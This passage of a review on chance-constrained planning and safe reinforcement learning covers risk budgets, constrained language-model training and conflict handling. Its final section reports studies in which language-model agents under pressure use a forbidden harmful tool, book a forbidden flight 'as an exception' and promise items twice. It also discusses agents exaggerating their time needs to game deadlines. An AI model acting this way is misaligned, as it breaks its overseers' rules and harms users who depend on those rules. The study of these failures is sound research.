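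Jiang and colleagues argue that raising this penalty far enough always produces a policy that meets the limit. For example, suppose the best policy without any limit scores 100 points, and the best policy that never exceeds the allowance scores 70. The agent can always get 70 points from the second policy, and no policy earns more than 100 before penalties, so the agent won't prefer a policy whose average penalty is more than 30. If the penalty is λ points per minute near rocks on any drive that exceeds the 10-minute allowance, each such drive loses more than 10λ points. The probability of exceeding the allowance is therefore less than 30/(10λ), and a λ of 150 keeps it below 2%.

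This argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy under the penalty and that some policy never exceeds the allowance. The second assumption fails if the harm is a collision and even the careful route has a 0.1% chance of one. When the limit covers a single yes-or-no event, penalizing only the drives that exceed it is the same as an ordinary harm penalty, so keeping a record doesn't help.

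A very large penalty can also make the agent too cautious. One of Jiang and colleagues' algorithms lowers the penalty by 5% at a time, down to a set minimum, while recent episodes stay within the allowance. In a grid world with pits, their agents met a limit on average cost after about 1,000 episodes. A competing method earned more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. In a simulated navigation task, CPO earned about as much reward as their method but broke the limit. Jiang and colleagues did not test limits on probability because they knew of no existing method for comparison.

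Sauté is an earlier method that also adds the remaining allowance to the state. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* found that when every step had a cost, agents trained with Sauté became so cautious that they often failed to reach their goal. Every step also uses time, so a designer should be careful about handling a deadline in the same way.

### Training on the probability of a safe mission

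A limit on the probability of any unsafe step during a mission gives a learning agent very little feedback. If a 200-step mission counts as a failure, the agent doesn't know which step was unsafe. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared giving the agent credit for each safe step, for each run of six consecutive safe steps, and for a whole safe mission. They set the threshold for each kind of feedback so that an agent that met it would complete at least 95% of its missions safely. They proved this with the same inequality that the spacecraft planners use.

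They trained a simulated ball and a simulated car on three tasks each. The table shows the percentage of missions with no unsafe step.

| Task | Credit for each safe step | Credit for a whole safe mission | Credit for six safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 60% | 61% | 87% |
| Ball, circle | 63% | 81% | 84% |
| Ball, reach | 66% | 76% | 80% |
| Car, run | 56% | 87% | 88% |
| Car, circle | 75% | 96% | 82% |
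| Car, reach | 89% | 97% | 88% |

Only two of the 18 results reach 95%, both from the car with credit for whole missions. That car earned less than half as much reward as the one with credit for six steps in the circle task, and almost nothing in the reach task. Chen and Paternain reasonably conclude that credit for six steps gives the best overall balance of reward and safety, but the agents trained that way failed on 12% to 20% of missions when the limit was 5%. The proof covers any policy that meets the threshold, but training did not find such a policy.

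A trained agent can also exceed the probability of success that its designer asked for. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* required a 50% probability of reaching the goal safely, and its agents reached their goals 78% to 94% of the time on four tasks. Its estimate of this probability is not a guaranteed bound, so a developer using either method has to test the final policy.

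In March 2026, Yi, Lu and Wu presented a more direct approach in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their program tries every action in every state many times to estimate the probabilities of what happens next. It then simulates every policy that makes no random choices, discards those whose estimated risk is above the limit, and returns the remaining policy with the highest reward.

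Yi and colleagues also calculate how much data this needs. The amount grows with the inverse square of the gap between the limit and the true probability of the policy closest to it, so halving the gap quadruples the data. The larger obstacle is the number of policies. With two actions, 10 states give 1,024 policies and 50 states give about a million billion. The program also has to try the dangerous actions, so a real rover could not safely collect the data.

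### How many harm-free trials are enough

Whatever the training method, a developer can test the finished policy by running it many times. If the true probability of harm is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that p is below the limit, this probability must be at most 5% when p equals the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

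| Limit on harm | Harm-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If harm occurs once during the test, testing a policy against a 1% limit takes 473 trials instead of 299. A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without harm, and one with a risk of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

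The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance and use a fresh test for the final policy. Suppose a team trains ten policies, each with a true risk of exactly 1%, and deploys the first to complete 299 trials without harm. There is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

Rare harm also makes training difficult. If the limit is 0.1% and the policy is exactly at it, about nine in ten batches of 100 drives contain no harm, and the multiplier falls a little after each one. When one rover is damaged, the measured rate jumps to 1%, ten times the limit, and the multiplier rises sharply. The agent also learns nothing from most batches about which actions cause harm. Averaging the rate over several batches steadies the multiplier but adds no information. If the developer knows which conditions are dangerous, they can add information by sampling those conditions more often, as Greenberg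 and colleagues did in their guarded maze.

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose a rover causes harm on 0.1% of drives on firm ground and 5% on soft ground. At the test site the ground is soft one day in 100, so the overall risk is 0.15%, within a 1% limit. At a new site the ground is soft one day in three, so the risk is 1.7%. More trials at the first site would make the estimate of 0.15% more precise, but they would not measure the risk at the second. A tighter deadline can also change the risk, because it encourages shortcuts. Retraining the agent makes the old test out of date too, because it produces a different policy.

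### Language models with a limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues applied primal-dual training to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarizes the method. People judge which of two replies is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. Two models learn from these judgments to score replies, one for helpfulness and the other for harm. The language model then learns to maximize its average helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score at or below a threshold.

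Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation" when very safe replies offset unsafe ones in this average. They started one experiment with a model whose average harm score was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer.

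Their alternative, RePO, penalizes only replies whose own harm score is above zero, so safe replies can't cancel out unsafe ones. The table shows what percentage of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, were safe before and after each kind of training.

| Training | Safe according to the harm model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
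| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

After Safe RLHF, the average harm score was −12.5, far below the threshold of zero, yet 9.4% of replies still scored above it. RePO is intended to make every reply safe, but by the same measure 3.9% were still unsafe. The harm model is a lenient test here because RePO used it during training. GPT-4 rated replies to a mostly separate set of prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable, but RePO did better than Safe RLHF on both.

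*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalizes only harm above the threshold, but it uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on average harm but adds a test that the trained model must pass. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts before training. It trains the model to meet a stricter limit than the real one, then uses the prompts it set aside to calculate an upper bound on the model's average harm. If the bound is above the real limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The developer chooses the permitted probability of releasing a model that breaks the limit, which was 10% in the experiments.

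In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never released an unsafe one. A method that failed 10% of the time would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time, so this is good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also tried five stricter thresholds in single runs. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's replies more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

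Another weakness of the harm scores in HC-RLHF is that a score of zero need not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful replies. The harm model learns only from comparisons showing which of two replies is worse, and adding 5 points to every score would fit those comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF reduces this problem by also training its harm model on labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe.

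The guarantee also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as before. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues point out that harmful requests may become more common after release, and that users may reword them to avoid detection.

### Limits on the rate of harmful replies

Recent work sets limits that are closer to a chance constraint. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of runs that break a rule. It adapts GRPO, a common training method that generates several answers to the same prompt and rewards each based on how it compares with the others.

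GRPO can cancel the effect of a multiplier because it divides the differences between answers' rewards by their spread. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the probability of harm, and two answers have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, which GRPO rescales to +1 and −1. Adding a harm penalty with a multiplier of 4 changes the rewards to 0 and −2, but GRPO rescales these to +1 and −1 too, so the penalty has no effect on training. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the reward and each penalty separately before combining them. In a grid world with 1% limits on stepping in lava and on letting the battery run low, this made training more stable.

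*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) applied limits of this kind to a small model that answers questions about text and images. The model was allowed to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and to refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. With ordinary GRPO rescaling, the harm multiplier rose above 3, but the model ended up no safer than one trained without limits.

Han also found that an inaccurate scorer changes the limit that training enforces. If a scorer underestimates the rate of harm by 3 percentage points, a 10% limit produces a model that causes harm 13% of the time. Han's scorer overestimated how often the model refused harmless requests, giving a rate of 18% when the true figure was 2%. Training therefore kept raising the penalty for refusing, which made it harder to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Han corrected the scorer using about 200 labelled replies for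 each question it had to answer.

| Training | Harmful replies to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, and harm was lower with the corrected scorer than with standard GRPO in every run. However, even the model without limits caused harm on fewer than 10% of these prompts. Han had trained the models on prompts chosen for their difficulty, so a 10% limit during training did not correspond to a 10% harm rate on the test. On HADES, a set of unseen image-based attacks, the limits reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above 10%. In a separate comparison, stricter limits led to less harm on new prompts, with rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% for limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, though the last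 rate still exceeded its limit.

All of these limits apply to an average over many prompts, so a model can meet them while doing much worse on one kind of request. An agent with such a limit could be reckless mainly on urgent tasks, like the rover that takes the shortcut on every soft-ground day.

Safe RLHF, RePO, HC-RLHF and Han's method all train models on replies to prompts, without a deadline. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent would still respect a limit learned in training when it is running out of time. The closest comparison is Girgis and colleagues' grid world, where the agent's battery loses charge at every step and the agent must stop to recharge it.

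A developer could train for deadlines by telling the agent how much time is left and giving urgent tasks their own risk limit and multiplier. Testing a 1% limit on those tasks would take 299 harm-free trials under time pressure, in addition to any trials without a deadline.

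## What to do when no plan meets both the deadline and the risk limit

Suppose the rover may be late on at most 10% of drives and cause harm on at most 2%. None of the three routes to the shelter meets both limits, because the rover is late too often on the careful and middle routes, and the shortcut is too dangerous. The owner has to relax at least one limit, and the table shows the smallest change that would work.

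| | Rover must commit to one route | Rover may choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Keep harm at 2% and raise the lateness limit to | 15% (middle route) | 13.0% |
| Keep lateness at 10% and raise the harm limit to | 5% (shortcut) | 2.8% |

Whether two limits conflict can depend on which policies the planner considers. With limits of 14% on the probability of lateness and 2% on the probability of harm, no single route meets both, but a planner that can mix the careful route and the shortcut can meet them.

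A rover that minimizes average penalties doesn't detect when no route meets both the deadline and the risk limit, because some route always has the lowest average loss. It takes the careful route if the harm penalty H is above 3.67 times the lateness penalty L, and the shortcut if H is below that. Either way, it breaks one of the owner's limits without reporting it.

A planner given limits on lateness and harm can prove that no plan meets both. If each percentage point of harm counts as 3.67 points of lateness, the careful route and the shortcut both score 20.4 and the middle route scores 22.3, so no mixture of them scores below 20.4. A policy that met both limits would score at most 10 + 3.67 × 2, or 17.3, so no mixture can meet both. The owner can check this proof in a minute without knowing how the planner works.

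### Refusing, waiting or doing less

The simplest response is to refuse to act. A rover that stays where it is will be late, but it won't hit anything. This is a good choice if a late arrival is worthless and the rover is safe where it stands. Staying still may be the most dangerous choice in a dark crater on the Moon, because the battery keeps draining.

The rover can also ask for a later deadline. If the careful route takes 50 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 12, the rover misses a 60-minute deadline about 20% of the time. Extending the deadline to 65.4 minutes lowers that to 10% and leaves the probability of harm at 0.1%, which would resolve the conflict if a person can move the deadline. A deadline set by sunset can't be moved, but the owner could send the rover out earlier the next day.

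A third response is to drop part of the task. When the lunar rover planner of Lamarre and colleagues finds no route to all its scientific targets within the risk limit, it removes the last target and searches again, repeating this until it finds an acceptable plan. If even heading straight for safety is too risky at the start, it returns "infeasible". After a fault on the way, that is no longer an option, so a rover with no acceptable plan follows the recovery policy, however risky that policy is.

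Repeatedly removing the last target is quick, but it can drop more targets than necessary. The rover has to visit its targets in order, so if the second of five is the dangerous one, the planner drops the last four and the rover visits only the first. Skipping only the second might have kept the last three in the plan.

The owner can also rank the limits in advance. Under the rule "Keep the probability of harm at or below 2%, then be late as rarely as possible", the rover takes the middle route, or a random mixture of routes if the owner permits one. This rule gives an answer whenever some policy meets the limit on harm, however tight the deadline. If the owner ranked lateness first, the rover would take the shortcut.

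For most tasks, an agent should first keep the probability of harm within a limit, then minimize lateness among the plans that meet it. This is much less strict than "minimize harm, then minimize lateness." Under that rule, a rover that is safe where it stands would never leave, and an agent would accept any amount of lateness to lower the probability of harm from 0.101% to 0.1%.

### Negotiating with a person

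Sometimes the owner doesn't know which limit to relax until they see the consequences of each choice. *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes a program that proposes changes to a schedule and revises them after each reply from the user. The user marks which time limits can move, says whether the risk limit can move, and rates how undesirable each kind of change would be.

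Like the schedulers for the underwater vehicle and the hotel, the program uses risk allocation to give each uncertain duration a range. If no schedule works for every duration in those ranges, it identifies which requirements conflict. Suppose a delivery arrives without warning between 10 and 15 minutes after it leaves the depot, and someone must open the gate exactly one minute before it arrives. This can't be guaranteed, because nobody can know when that minute begins. The program could let the gate open as the delivery arrives, or plan only for deliveries that take 15 minutes, which uses up more of the permitted risk. It looks for the set of changes with the lowest penalty that removes every conflict found so far, then checks again. If the user rejects a proposal, the program treats the objection as another requirement.

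In the paper's example, it is 8:00 and a scientist wants an underwater robot to observe a volcanic eruption, expected at 10:00 with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The robot needs at least 45 minutes to travel each way and 30 minutes to take samples after the eruption. The scientist allows three hours for the mission and a 5% risk of failure. But the robot can be back by 11:00 only if the volcano erupts by 9:45, so the mission would fail about 70% of the time, far above the 5% limit.

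The program first requests 4 hours and 10 minutes, but the scientist allows four hours at most. The program then requests raising the risk limit to 7.3%, the probability that the eruption comes before 8:45, when the robot arrives, or after 10:45, when too little time remains. The scientist refuses. Finally, the program requests cutting six minutes from the return trip, and the scientist agrees.

The last proposal may be a shortcut. If 45 minutes is the fastest safe return trip, a 39-minute trip adds a risk of damage that the 5% limit on timing failures doesn't cover. The scientist would then need a separate limit on harm, as the hotel would if its staff could clear rooms faster by risking damage to the furniture.

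Yu and colleagues built the program into an advisory system for oceanographers and tested its speed on 2,000 simulated dives. They allowed 30 seconds for each, about as long as users will usually wait. The program found a schedule or a set of changes for 1,640 dives when the durations followed uniform distributions, but for only 453 when they followed normal distributions, which make the optimization much harder. For the other 1,547, the user would have learned only that time had run out, not whether a plan existed. The test did not measure whether people made better decisions with the program.

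A later paper, *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty*, describes an algorithm that can list several changes, starting with the one the user should like best. Showing the alternatives together makes the trade-off easier to see than proposing one change at a time. The order still depends on the penalties the user assigned, so a badly chosen exchange rate between minutes and risk can push a good option down the list. The user can still choose that option, which is impossible when the same exchange rate is built into an agent's reward.

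### When to stop trying

An agent working alone may have to decide whether a goal is still worth pursuing. It can't base that decision on the average time to reach the goal, which is infinite if the agent might never reach it. Planners can instead set a finite penalty for giving up, or find the policies with the highest probability of success and choose the one with the lowest cost.

With a penalty of G for giving up, an attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p is worthwhile if

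c + (1 − p)G < G, or c < pG.

If the penalty for giving up equals 100 hours of work, a 50% chance of success justifies up to 50 hours. The drawback is that the agent gives up on a goal that would take 120 hours, even when it is certain to succeed.

The success-first rule has the opposite fault. Suppose one plan takes 2 hours and succeeds 95% of the time, while another takes 20 hours and succeeds 95.1% of the time. Under this rule, the agent picks the second plan and spends 18 extra hours on every attempt to gain one more success per 1,000 attempts. With a penalty G for giving up, the agent would pick the second plan only if G were above 18,000 hours.

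Neither rule reliably prevents harm. If every failed attempt ends in a crash with a penalty of K, and time costs nothing, the agent tries whenever (1 − p)K < G. If K equals G, it tries however small its chance of success. To make it give up when that chance is below 90%, the designer must set K to ten times G. The success-first rule would attempt a drive with a 1% chance of arriving and a 99% chance of a crash, because giving up has no chance of success. A designer can use either rule safely by applying it only to policies that already meet a limit on harm.

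### A fresh limit at every replan

The lunar rover's total risk can exceed its mission limit because its planner applies a fresh limit after each fault, and the excess can grow with every new plan. If an agent makes 20 plans and takes the full 1% risk allowed under each before making the next, the total probability of harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show how replanning can exceed a risk limit, using a racetrack with two sharp bends. A car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first bend at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance of crashing at 70 mph. With a 10% limit for the whole track, the best plan is to take the first bend at 100 and the second at 70. But once the car is through the first bend, the planner applies the 10% limit again and raises the speed for the second bend to 90. The total probability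 of a crash is 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%.

The planner keeps a running risk budget, from which it subtracts the risk of each step as the vehicle takes it, including the risk of an emergency stop straight afterwards. If the planner can't find a plan within the remaining budget, the vehicle stops. On the racetrack, the first bend uses the whole 10% budget, so the car has to take the second at 70.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with three others, testing each in 1,000 simulated trials in which a vehicle met another turning at a junction. The risk limit was 1%.

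| Planner | Trials with a collision | Average navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one plan and never revises it | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh limit, expecting to learn nothing new | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans with a fresh limit, using optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Running budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The planner with the running budget stayed within the limit but used all of it. It had about ten times as many collisions as the second planner, and its cost was 0.6% lower. The second planner's fresh limits caused no problems here because each trial contained only one risky event.

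A risk budget can also let an agent take a large risk when a deadline is close. Suppose a rover's budget allows a 0.2% probability of harm per drive, and the rover can carry forward what it doesn't use. The careful route uses 0.1%. After 48 careful drives, the rover has enough unused risk to take a shortcut with a 5% probability of harm on the 49th. The total stays within the budget, but the rover will probably take the shortcut on a day when it is running late. A separate cap on the risk of each drive prevents this.

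*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) instead compares each new plan with the previous one. From the current position, the new plan's probability of finishing the mission safely must be at least a discounted version of the old plan's. The old plan always passes this test, so the agent always has a permitted plan. On the racetrack, the old plan was certain to get through the second bend, so a new plan with a 90% chance fails the test if the discount is small.

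### Keeping track of risk part-way through

A planner can prepare for delays in advance by working out how much risk remains at every point in its plan, as the lunar planner does. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) calls this the execution risk and gives a general formula for it:

risk now = r + (1 − r) × (average risk at the next state),

where r is the risk in the current state.

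Suppose a rover has a 2% limit for a whole drive. The first stretch carries a 0.5% risk. The rover then has a 90% chance of being on schedule and a 10% chance of being delayed. If the rest of the drive carries a 0.5% risk when it is on schedule, the limit requires

0.5% + 99.5% × (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × risk when delayed) ≤ 2%,

so the delayed rover may take a risk of up to 10.6%, and the shortcut is allowed. If the rest of the drive carries a 1.6% risk when the rover is on schedule, the delayed rover may take only 0.7%, and the shortcut is ruled out. The rover's position after the delay is the same in both cases. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, identify this dependence on the rest of the policy as the reason that earlier methods needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems.

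The planning algorithm RAO\* applies the calculation to agents that are unsure about their situation, such as a rover that can't tell whether the ground ahead is soft. The agent assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as it makes observations. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, describe how the algorithm builds a tree of actions and observations and makes an optimistic estimate of the execution risk on each branch. If even that estimate is too high, the algorithm discards the branch without exploring it further. They tested it on restoring power supplies and on autonomous science agents.

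*Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) disputes the claim that RAO\* produces optimal policies, objecting that it does not always find the best policy and gives no bound on how far it falls short. A planner with this weakness might ask a person for extra time that a better plan wouldn't need. RAO\* also returns only policies without randomness, so it would miss the mixture that meets limits of 14% and 2%.

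Execution risk prevents the planner from starting over with a full limit partway through, because each branch inherits only the risk that the rest of the plan leaves unused. But it permits the 10.6% risk for a delayed rover, since delays are rare. Lamarre and colleagues avoid this by applying their limit at every point along the route. A designer who wants both protections can limit each branch to the inherited limit or 2%, whichever is lower. In the first case above, the delayed rover must then stay within 2%, so it can't take the shortcut.

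### The cost of asking

An agent that often reports a conflict isn't much use. If a rover stops for instructions on one drive in five, its owner may start approving requests without reading them. Asking also takes time. With 60 minutes until sunset, a rover that takes the careful route is late 20% of the time, but if it first waits 10 minutes for an answer, it is late 50% of the time. It should therefore ask before the task starts, or do something useful and safe while it waits.

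In *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations*, McGhan, Murray and colleagues reduce the number of questions by letting different parts of a spacecraft's software settle different conflicts. Ground operators set the overall risk limit. An upper planner chooses waypoints and sets a power limit for reaching each one, and a lower planner finds the detailed path. If the lower planner can't find a path within the power limit, it reports the failure, makes the rover safe and waits. The upper planner may then relax the power limit or choose another route, but it can't relax the operators' risk limit. If no plan meets that limit, the rover stops and contacts the ground.

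In tests on simulated rovers, a simplified version of the software drove around an unexpected obstacle without involving the upper planner, made a more cautious plan when a motor weakened, and called for human help only when the motor failed.

If an agent is rewarded for meeting a deadline it can renegotiate, it may have a reason to exaggerate how much time it needs, because a later deadline is easier to meet. On the careful route, moving the deadline from 60 to 75 minutes cuts the chance of being late from 20% to about 2%, even though the rover drives no better. A program can also request too much time without exaggerating. In the volcano example, 4 hours and 6 minutes would have met the 5% limit, but the program first requested 4 hours and 10 minutes.

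The owner can remove most of this incentive to exaggerate by continuing to score the agent against the original deadline, and can also check its forecasts against what happens. If an agent says it will be late on 10% of drives even with an extension, but then arrives on time 30 times in a row, the forecast was probably too pessimistic. If it were accurate, a run like that would happen only about 4% of the time. Exaggeration is less of a worry with a program that only searches for the smallest change than with an agent that has learned how its requests affect its score.

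### Writing the default in advance

The designer should decide what happens in a conflict before the agent meets one, because there may be no time to ask and the agent may be the only one who knows. For the rover, the instructions might be:

1. Keep the probability of harm at or below 2% over the whole drive, and at or below 2% from every point along it. Replanning does not renew the limit.
2. Within that limit, be late as rarely as possible.
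3. If the forecast probability of lateness is above 10%, tell the owner before setting off and list the possible changes. If no answer comes within two minutes, follow the first two rules.
4. Only the owner may move the deadline or drop a delivery. Nobody may raise the limit on harm during a drive.
5. If the planner finds no route within the limit on harm, or runs out of time to search, stay put if that is safe. Otherwise take the least harmful route known and report it.

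The fifth rule is needed because a limit doesn't rank the options it forbids, so it provides no way to choose when every option is forbidden. A lunar rover in the dark would use the rule's second half far more often than a delivery rover in a warehouse, so the lunar rover's designer should spend more effort on finding safe places to stop.

On an ordinary day, the rover with these instructions reports a 15% chance of lateness and takes the middle route. On a soft-ground day, it reports a 90% chance and takes the careful route unless the owner cancels the trip or moves the deadline.

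## How language-model agents behave under deadline pressure

Rules written in advance help only if the agent still follows them when short of time. Researchers have tested this with language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. They applied pressure through text, such as a message that a deadline was less than an hour away. They did not deduct reward for lateness or train the agents on the results. The experiments therefore show how trained models respond to urgent wording, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a reward penalty encourages shortcuts or a limit on harm prevents them.

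### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models workplace tasks, each with two tools for completing it. One tool was safe. The instructions forbade the other and described the damage it would do. For example, an agent auditing a company's encryption system could complete the audit properly or clear the warning flags by force. The tools were simulated, and the safe one always returned an error.

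The agent had up to 12 turns to work on the task. If it gave up or ran out of turns without using the forbidden tool, it received another 12 turns and a message urging it to finish. There were 12 of these messages, each more intense than the last.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any message and in 46.9% by the end of the sequence. The final rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models broke the rule even though they almost always answered that the tool was off limits when the researchers asked them directly.

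Each sequence of messages used one of six kinds of pressure:

| Kind of pressure | Average use of the forbidden tool by the end |
|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% |
| Fewer resources | 48.2% |
| Time | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent | 45.3% |
| Offers of influence | 42.8% |

Time pressure had about the same effect as the other kinds of pressure, but the deadline was only one of several things that changed with its intensity. The deadline went from over six months away at the lowest intensity to less than an hour away at the highest. As the intensity rose, the messages also described larger losses from delay, offered more resources, and came from higher-ranking senders, from automated systems up to senior executives. The interval between progress checks fell from a month to a second. An agent that used the forbidden tool might have been responding to any of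 these changes.

The agents under pressure also had more chances to use the tool. The 18.6% covers at most 12 turns, and the 46.9% covers up to 156. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round of 12 turns would have used it in 5% of scenarios after the first round and 49% after the thirteenth, even if the messages had no effect.

Averaged over the models, 35% of the misuse happened before the first message and another 23% after the mildest one, so more than half of it followed repeated errors and at most one mild message. The GPT-4o results are better evidence that the messages mattered. Its misuse rose from 4.7% of scenarios before any message to 46.1% by the end, and nearly all of the later misuse came immediately after a message. But GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds, and any new message, urgent or not, would have set it working again. Isolating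 the effect of urgency would require a comparison group that received 12 neutral messages.

The safe tool never worked, so the experiment tests what agents do when they have no permitted way to finish. The rover would be in the same position if the careful route were always blocked. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would choose a forbidden tool to save time when a slower, safe one works.

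The agents also relied heavily on the tool's name. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its effects, misuse by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A limit on harm would be of little use if an agent notices harm only when an action's name suggests it.

### A train that arrives five hours late

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, put agents in more direct conflicts between a deadline and a rule. In one case, a user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the agent is not allowed to book air travel. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest one arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, it reasons that it must put the user's arrival first and book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgency cues, the agent also fails to find a suitable route, but it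 apologizes and reports that no permitted route is available.

This comparison is useful because the wording changed while the available routes stayed the same. However, one case can't show how often urgent wording has this effect.

The main experiment covered travel planning, web browsing, software tool use and a medical scenario. In the high-pressure tasks, the agent had strict rules and a goal that was hard or impossible to reach without breaking them. In the table, adherence is the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step. Success is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal, with or without breaking rules, or correctly refused an impossible task.

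| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents give up safety to reach their goals. GPT-4o fits this description, because its success rate rose by 8 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded less often. Even GPT-4o's rise could come from either rule-breaking successes or correct refusals, because the success rate counts both. Rule-breaking is the more likely explanation, since GPT-4o also followed fewer rules, but confirming it would require separate figures for each.

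Pressure also explains only some of the violations. GPT-4o failed to follow 29% of the applicable rules even under low pressure, and Jiang and Tang attribute the smallest model's failures mainly to forgetting rules in long conversations. In a preliminary test, they extended travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps or made the tools unreliable, without adding urgent messages. Both changes reduced the share of requirements that the agents met. An agent that is running late will often be far into a long task that has already had several errors, so the deadline may contribute little to the mistakes it makes near the end.

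The researchers then tried to improve adherence under high pressure. When safety prompts stated the rules prominently and repeatedly, adherence rose from 32.8% to 40.9% for Qwen3-32B but fell from 54.5% to 51.1% for GPT-4o. Asking the agents to check their own plans for violations made little difference for either model.

Another method kept urgent messages and tool errors away from the part of the agent that plans. It raised adherence from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. The planner still needs to know the deadline, but a developer could state it simply as a time, without the pleas and warnings.

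### More deals and more items sold twice

A seller in a hurry can promise one item to two buyers in case the first backs out. This makes a sale by the deadline more likely, but it may leave one buyer with nothing. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this shortcut in a simulated online marketplace.

The researchers ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents using a single model. They then made copies of each market, put 20 agents in each copy under the control of one of five models, such as GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran the copies for another week. In one set of copies, the 20 agents had ordinary instructions, which told them to list only items they owned and describe them truthfully. In another set, the instructions also told them to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, and added a payment deadline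 and a cap on the price of each purchase.

| | Ordinary instructions | With targets and deadlines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals agreed | 1,457 | 1,921 | +32% |
| Attempts to promise one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 | +51% |
| Double promises carried through | 58 | 95 | +64% |
| Attempts per 1,000 deals | 49 | 56 | +14% |

All five models made more attempts with targets and deadlines, but much of the increase may reflect the larger number of deals. If attempts had grown in proportion to deals, there would have been 94, which is 13 fewer than the actual count. With counts this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. The rate per deal is also rough, because the deals include purchases and only sellers can promise an item twice.

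The increase matters more if a risk limit covers the number of double promises in a week than if it covers the rate per deal. The rate would hardly change, but the weekly count would include 37 more double promises that were carried through, each of which could disappoint a buyer.

The agents may have promised the same item twice by accident, not as a deliberate gamble. An agent that handles more negotiations at once can more easily lose track of what it has promised, and the simulated platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. If it did, a seller could not promise the same item twice, however tight the deadline.

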